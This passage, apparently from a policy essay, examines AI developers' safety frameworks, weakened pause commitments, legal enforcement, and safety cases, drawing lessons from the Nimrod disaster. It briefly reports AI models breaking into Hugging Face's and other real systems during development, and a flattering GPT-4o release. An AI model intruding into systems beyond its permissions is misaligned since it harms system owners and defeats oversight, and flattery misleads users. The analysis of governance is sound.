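Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now deal with manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring for misuse after release. OpenAI also said it would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, whereas its earlier limit was "medium". This change is partly relabelling, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. But OpenAI did loosen its commitments by saying it might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Fortune found experts divided, with several praising the company for publishing the update at all.

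Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added manipulation to its framework. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* describes the new threshold, which covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The two companies considered much the same risk, so what a framework covers seems to depend on the company's judgement as well as the evidence.

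Google DeepMind's thresholds also vary in how much they require. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* includes levels for models that might undermine human control, but describes them as exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. An outside analysis of the April 2026 version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds it an improvement overall, but with a thin governance section and too much reliance on internal judgement for outsiders to hold the company to account.

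Anthropic narrowed its security standard's requirement on insiders just before it first activated the standard, in the same month. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risks the standard was meant to address. That may be right, but given the timing, Anthropic should expect people to suspect that it couldn't meet the original requirement.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

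Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the company's original commitment as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. The promise didn't depend on what anyone else did.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with two lists. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do but says it can't commit to alone.

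One reason Anthropic gave was that its tests couldn't clearly establish when a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It also said that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company, such as security that could stop the most capable state hackers. Its underlying argument was that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

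Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits Anthropic to delays in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay until it had matched their precautions.

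Anthropic says it is worried about a close race with at least one careless competitor, which meets neither condition. In that case, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The second condition is also hard to meet. If each of five competitors had an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence of its precautions, the chance that all five would do so would be about 33% (0.8^5).

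A pause by one company might achieve little if its competitors continue, but every developer can make that argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Conditional promises could solve this if the companies could verify one another's safeguards, because each would then have a reason to stop when the others did. Without verification, each can assume that a rival is being careless and keep going. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it feared had not yet arisen when it made the change.

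In return, Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. An outsider must review any report that covers a model able to automate AI research and omits important information. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures. Like an audit of a management system, this check covers the process and does not assess whether the models are safe.

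*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything. Both points seem right, but the more honest policy gives employees who want to delay a launch less to point to.

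Anthropic has been fairly open about smaller lapses. In 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, according to its record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It then doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. The explanation is plausible, but the company still responded to a missed deadline by relaxing it.

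### The first Critical model

OpenAI's framework got its most serious test in August 2026, when the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent. It also said it would work with government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model.

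Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that type on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to the public with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers was due to get the most advanced cyber features.

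This is probably the best evidence that a framework can change what a developer does. OpenAI identified a danger, told the public within a day, and gave up training time in a very competitive market. A company that treated its framework as publicity could have found a reason to rate the model High.

It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its exact promise. The 2025 framework required it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but it halted only some of the work. That would be consistent with the framework if the new security rules counted as the required standard. But OpenAI wrote those rules, judged that Astra met them and released the model, all within 27 days of its first warning. It was also rewriting the framework at the time.

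This is reasonably defensible, because OpenAI could hardly have specified every safeguard in 2025 for a model that didn't exist, and a complete halt would have stopped the work needed to test and secure the model. A developer could still reduce the problem by having an outside body approve the standard before anyone knows whether the next model will meet it.

The same month's news also showed that a decision about whether to release a model can come too late to prevent harm. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during testing.

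### Which promises are legally binding?

Until recently, a developer that broke its framework mainly risked embarrassment. Three sets of rules now give some of these commitments legal force:

| Rules | When they apply | What large developers must do | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks; explain any material change within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
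| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

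The EU code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act's mandatory duties. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write and follow a framework, and can use this to show that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way. The framework duties in the two state laws apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

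California's law requires each company to follow its published framework, but it doesn't set the thresholds or say when a developer must pause. A company can publish a weaker framework if it explains why. A developer that promised in its framework to pause and then carried on would break the law, unless it had deleted the promise first. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the framework.

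OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their own safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover Californian and European rules, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. There are innocent reasons to separate them, since each law defines catastrophic risk in its own way. But a promise made only in the voluntary document may not be enforceable as part of the compliance document.

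Regulators could still bring a case against a company that falsely claimed to have paused. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and general law on deceptive claims could apply too. To make a promise to pause binding, legislators would have to specify when a developer must stop and who decides when it may resume.

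## What separates a real safety argument from paperwork?

Anyone who decides to release or stop an AI system needs reasons that other people can check. Companies in industries such as nuclear power, railways and offshore oil set out their reasons in a safety case. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which guides the British armed forces, defines one as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

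A safety case can lead engineers to change a design, but it can also convince people that a dangerous machine is safe. The main difference between a good one and a bad one is whether someone seriously looked for flaws in the argument and had the power to act on what they found.

### Claim, context, argument, evidence and doubts

Safety cases spread in Britain after disasters such as the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people in 1988. Older rules mostly listed the precautions companies had to take. In a safety case, a company must identify its own hazards and explain why its precautions are enough. This approach suits technology that changes faster than the rules.

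*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump to show how the parts of a safety case fit together. The claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The context specifies which pump, what counts as routine use and how much risk is acceptable. The argument divides the claim by hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. If the company has dealt with each of these and missed no other serious hazard, the pump is safe enough. Evidence, such as test results, has to support each step.

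Hawkins wants the writers of a safety argument to look for doubts at every step, rather than leave this to a reviewer at the end. Some doubts contradict a claim. Reports that patients had allergic reactions to a pump's materials, for example, would show that the list of hazards was incomplete. Other doubts concern whether the evidence supports the claim. If the factory has changed the pump since the engineers wrote the design document, the pump may still be safe, but their analysis describes the earlier version.

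The writers can answer a doubt by providing evidence, changing the design or the argument, giving better reasons to trust the evidence, setting rules for how people use the system, or monitoring it for signs of trouble. Hawkins recommends leaving the answered doubts in the document so that readers can see what the writers considered.

### A safety case for the refund assistant

The online retailer could fit a first version of its safety case on one page:

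- **Claim:** In any month, no more than 1% of conversations contain a refund error that staff have not corrected by the end of the next working day.
- **Context:** The current model and refund policy, up to 50,000 conversations a month, and staff who read every transcript.
- **Argument:** The assistant makes errors in about 2% of conversations and reviewers catch about 70% of them, which leaves 0.6%.
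- **Evidence:** A trial of the assistant, a test in which reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted errors, and a log of when staff read each transcript.
- **Doubts:** Reviewers may be worse than the test suggests, they may fall behind at Christmas, and errors may be concentrated among certain customers.

The first doubt is manageable. A result of 35 out of 50 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 56%, which would leave uncorrected errors in 0.88% of conversations, still below the 1% limit. At that catch rate, the limit would be exceeded if the assistant's own error rate rose above about 2.3% (1% / 0.44), so that is a sensible level for the retailer to set an alarm.

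At Christmas, reading 80,000 transcripts at two minutes each would take almost 2,700 hours, about 1,000 more than in a normal month. The context limits the claim to 50,000 conversations, so in December the retailer has to hire more reviewers or let the assistant handle fewer requests.

The argument fails on the third doubt. If 5% of customers write in Spanish and the planted transcripts match that share, only two or three of the 50 are in Spanish. Reviewers could miss all of them and still catch 35. The retailer should limit the claim to English until it has planted enough errors in Spanish transcripts. In the meantime, Spanish-speaking staff should handle conversations in Spanish.

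The retailer could instead have ticked off a checklist for the same assistant:

| Ticked item | What the tick leaves unanswered | What the safety case adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tested before release | What result would have stopped the release? | A 2% error rate in the trial, and a limit it has to meet |
| Humans review decisions | How many errors do they miss? | About 30%, or 44% on a pessimistic reading |
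| Performance monitored | What would make someone act? | An error rate above 2.3% |
| Fairness considered | Fairness to whom? | No good evidence yet for customers who write in Spanish |

The safety case doesn't show that 1% is an acceptable limit or that the refund policy is fair, and it can't cover a hazard that nobody thought of. The retailer also needs a checklist so that someone remembers tasks like lowering the refund limit after a sale, and it can use the safety case to decide which checks belong on the list.

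### The Nimrod disaster

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a pipe that carried hot air from the engines. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the government inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Engineers had a chance to find these flaws when they wrote the Nimrod's safety case. The safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The defence company BAE Systems did most of the work, a Ministry of Defence project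 team finished it, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser.

The Military Aviation Authority recounts several errors about the aircraft in the resulting safety case. The safety case relied on fire detection and suppression in the area where the fire later started, but that area had neither. It said the hot pipe was used only while the engines started, though crews used it throughout the flight. It also relied on insulation that had gaps and was in poor condition in places.

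The Nimrod aircraft's safety case put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006, operational Nimrods had about one such leak every two weeks. A mechanic could probably have corrected the estimate in a short conversation. If the estimate applied to a whole aircraft, it would take almost 3,000 Nimrods flying around the clock to produce 26 leaks a year.

According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the recorded hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The risk of fire from the hot pipe carried both labels. The review found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how much remained unfinished. The project team later rated the fire risk "tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

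The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have objected, but hardly any of them knew the safety case existed. Haddon-Cave (2017) adds in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The review concluded that this assumption had turned the safety case into a "tick-box" exercise. In November 2004, while work on it was still going on, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which the review said should have been a wake-up call. Money also mattered, because the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years.

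The review concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the disaster. The engineers had already identified the fire risk and only had to finish assessing it, which supports that conclusion even though warnings are easier to see for investigators who know where a fire started than for engineers looking through hundreds of possible hazards.

### Twelve faults and their remedies

The review found twelve faults common to military safety cases. Its recommendations cover most of them:

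| Faults | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Too long; too expensive for the risk involved; as much attention to trivial hazards as to catastrophic ones | Make them succinct, proportionate and light on documents |
| Obscure language; left on a shelf once finished | Make them easy to understand and accessible |
| Written by outside consultants; little input from operators and mechanics | Write them in-house, with a major role for front-line staff |
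| Written only to comply with rules; written to show that the aircraft is safe, without asking why it might not be | Call them "risk cases", and focus on managing risk |
| Based on decades-old design documents; no attention to ageing | Keep one concise risk case up to date throughout the aircraft's life |
| Audits of the process, not the substance | Make regulators and auditors thoroughly independent |

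According to *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), the government accepted almost all of the review's recommendations. It created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. The new name for safety cases did not last, and the authority's manual still uses "safety case". The review's remedies were evidently hard to follow, since the authority's own manual acknowledges that later safety cases were too often just a store of evidence, with nothing to connect it to a claim.

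The manual includes advice from the engineer Tim Kelly, who described seven traps. One is the "apologetic" safety case, which a company writes after it has finished the design. The writers discover that something doesn't work as intended, but a redesign would cost too much, so they look for reasons why the flaw doesn't matter. Another trap is the elaborate diagram that makes a weak argument look rigorous.

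Employees who write a safety case in-house may be reluctant to criticise their own product. Outside consultants are freer to criticise it but know less about how people use it. The retailer could have its customer service staff write the safety case and pay an outsider to look for flaws in it. If it bought a finished safety case from the assistant's supplier, nobody at the company would need to understand why the assistant was safe.

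### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the best-known critic of safety cases. Her main objection, as Hawkins summarises it, is confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She also objects that companies often write the safety case after finishing the design and treat it as paperwork.

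The two sides draw different lessons from the Nimrod accident. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* says that the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor. Haddon-Cave did find that military safety cases had given people a false sense of security, but he blamed how they were written and reviewed, and he still calls the method "invaluable". His defence is reasonable, although critics can fairly reply that a method should be judged partly by how ordinary organisations use it.

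Accident rates don't settle whether safety cases work. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) states that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) reports that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea and stopped after safety cases were introduced. Neither comparison isolates the effect of safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules and companies had many reasons to become more careful after Piper Alpha.

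In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". This is a significant concession from supporters of the method, who work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of it. Engineers who write safety cases often think well of them, but most of the evidence consists of interviews and accounts of individual projects.

Habli and colleagues accept that confirmation bias is a risk, but reject the claim that companies always wait until the end of development to write safety cases. They also argue that safety cases are best compared with other ways of spending the same money, such as following detailed technical standards. This is difficult because few companies will pay to assure the same aircraft twice using different methods.

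Hawkins's main answer to confirmation bias is to make looking for doubts a regular part of the work. This is sensible, but he illustrates it with the insulin pump and doesn't compare it with other methods. Writers who choose their own doubts can choose ones that are easy to answer, which is partly why Hawkins includes an independent review.

### Safety cases for the most capable AI models

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) propose that developers write a safety case before major decisions, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer would examine it, and the board or a regulator would decide. The model would be presumed unsafe unless the developer could convincingly argue otherwise.

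Their illustrative safety case treats a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. The developer can't show that the risk is lower than this by counting failures, as the retailer can. That would take about 30 million years without such an event, by the same rule of thumb that gave the retailer 299 tests. The developer has to argue on other grounds, such as that the model isn't capable enough to cause such harm.

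That argument weakens as models improve. OpenAI could no longer use it for Astra's cyber abilities after concluding that the model met its Critical threshold. A developer in this position has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't use its abilities to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable models.

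In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers should be asked to publish risk reports rather than safety cases. A risk report compiles the evidence about how much catastrophic risk a company's AI poses now and in the near future. Greenblatt expects that companies under pressure to produce safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, that criticism of a bad safety case wouldn't lead to strong action, and that employees would be less likely to look for evidence of danger.

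He is less opposed to safety cases than he sounds. He thinks developers should say when they can no longer make a convincing argument for safety, and should perhaps include an attempted safety case in the risk report, with criticism of it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) replies that a proper safety case already requires people to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is criticising the "paper safety" that safety engineers have criticised for years. That is true of the method as the paper describes it, but Greenblatt is predicting how AI companies would use it, and Nimrod is a reason to take his prediction seriously.

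Risk reports have weaknesses too. Anthropic's first ran to 104 pages, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary, suggested adding a section called "Risks Not Considered". Readers of either type of document need to know what the company left out. What the document is called probably matters less than whether the company rewards employees for finding problems.

### Should the safety case start before training?

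Feakins and colleagues have a different complaint, that most research on AI safety cases starts too late because it concentrates on whether to release a finished model. A developer tests the model, finds nothing too dangerous and argues that it is safe to deploy. The researchers point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash during tests.

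To start earlier on the risk of a model giving out weapons information, a developer could first consider which dangerous material to remove from the training data. It can't remove everything, so it could then train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add safeguards for requests that still get through. Finally, a named person would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Each measure can create new problems. For example, training a model on people's preferences can make it more likely to flatter them.

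The break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument, because OpenAI had not yet released the model responsible. But the criticism applies more to the research than to OpenAI's framework, which includes safeguards during development for Critical models.

The comparison with aircraft has limits, because engineers understand fairly well why a stronger wing is less likely to break, while AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. They can record their decisions from the start, but those decisions may be weaker evidence of safety than an aircraft designer's. AI developers will have to rely more on tests of the finished model, even if Feakins and colleagues are right that tests aren't enough.

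Starting early mainly saves the retailer money. Before it signs a contract, it can ask the supplier for a Spanish test or decide that the assistant will never refuse a refund by itself. After the launch, either change would mean renegotiating the contract or rebuilding part of the system.

### Five tests for substance

The Nimrod case and the debate about safety cases suggest five tests for telling a real safety argument from paperwork. The tests also apply to audits and impact assessments. Nobody has shown that companies that pass all five have fewer accidents, but the Nimrod safety case would have failed most of them.

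The costs matter most to small firms. Suppose a shop with ten employees buys an assistant that handles 1,000 customer conversations a month, including some refunds. The hours here are rough estimates:

| Test | What the shop does | Hours in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| A specific claim about a specific system | Writes a page on the version, task and error limit | 4 |
| Evidence that could have come out badly | Collects and marks 59 test conversations | 6 |
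| An independent reviewer who can stop the system | Swaps reviews with another small firm | 8 |
| A record of changed decisions | Spends 15 minutes a month on a log | 3 |
| Revision when the system changes | Repeats the tests after each of four updates | 24 |

**A specific claim** describes a real system as people use it. The Nimrod safety case described fire protection that the aircraft didn't have. "Our AI is safe and fair" is too vague to test, and a certificate for a company's management system isn't a claim about any particular product. The shop might claim that the current version of its assistant gives a wrong answer about refunds in fewer than 5% of conversations. Writing this down takes an afternoon, although the owner may have to press the supplier to find out which version the shop uses.

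**Evidence that could have come out badly** requires a test that an unsafe system would probably fail, such as the retailer's test with planted errors. The company should also write down the pass mark before it sees the results, or it may decide afterwards that whatever score it got was good enough.

If the shop used the retailer's method and found no errors in 59 tests drawn at random from real conversations, it could be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%. This takes little work but isn't very reassuring, because an error rate just below 5% would still mean almost 50 wrong answers a month. Matching the retailer's 1% would take about eight more hours of marking.

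**The reviewer** needs independence and power. QinetiQ was supposed to be independent but signed off reports it hadn't read. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something was wrong with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the company released it anyway. A reviewer should have to list what they examined, which doubts they raised and how the company answered them.

This is the hardest test for a small firm, because everyone there works for the owner. Swapping reviews with a similar business takes each firm about a day, half on the other firm's system. A friendly reviewer may be too gentle or know too little about AI, so the shop may prefer to pay a specialist for a few hours. The owner also has to agree in writing to switch the assistant off if the reviewer finds a serious fault. Staff would then have to answer about 33 customers a day, which takes more than three hours at six minutes each.

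**A record of changed decisions** shows whether the safety work had any effect. It might include a launch the company delayed, a feature it dropped or extra reviewers it paid for because of something it found. If four years of safety work on an old aircraft lead to no important changes, either the aircraft is remarkably safe or the people doing the work aren't looking hard enough.

Keeping a log of changes costs the company almost nothing, though the changes themselves may be expensive. Employees could fill the log with trivial changes to make the process look useful, so a reader should look for at least one decision that required time or money. A simple system may not need any changes in its first few months, but a log that is still empty after several updates is somewhat suspicious.

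**Revision** is easy to neglect because it never ends. The changes that trigger a review of the retailer's controls can also make its safety case outdated. An incident should also prompt a revision, as the burst duct should have in 2004.

This is the largest cost in the table for the shop. The shop needs new test conversations after each update, and it may not know when an update has happened. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates. If the shop is too small a customer to get that term, it can ask the assistant the same ten questions every week and investigate if the answers change.

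The total is about 45 hours in the first year, slightly more than one employee's working week. Haddon-Cave's advice to keep safety cases proportionate suggests doing less if the assistant only answers questions about opening hours. The shop could also leave refunds to its staff, which would remove the most serious hazard. At six minutes per request, handling 20 refund requests a month would take staff 24 hours a year. Handling 100 a month would take 120 hours, more than the safety case takes in its first year.
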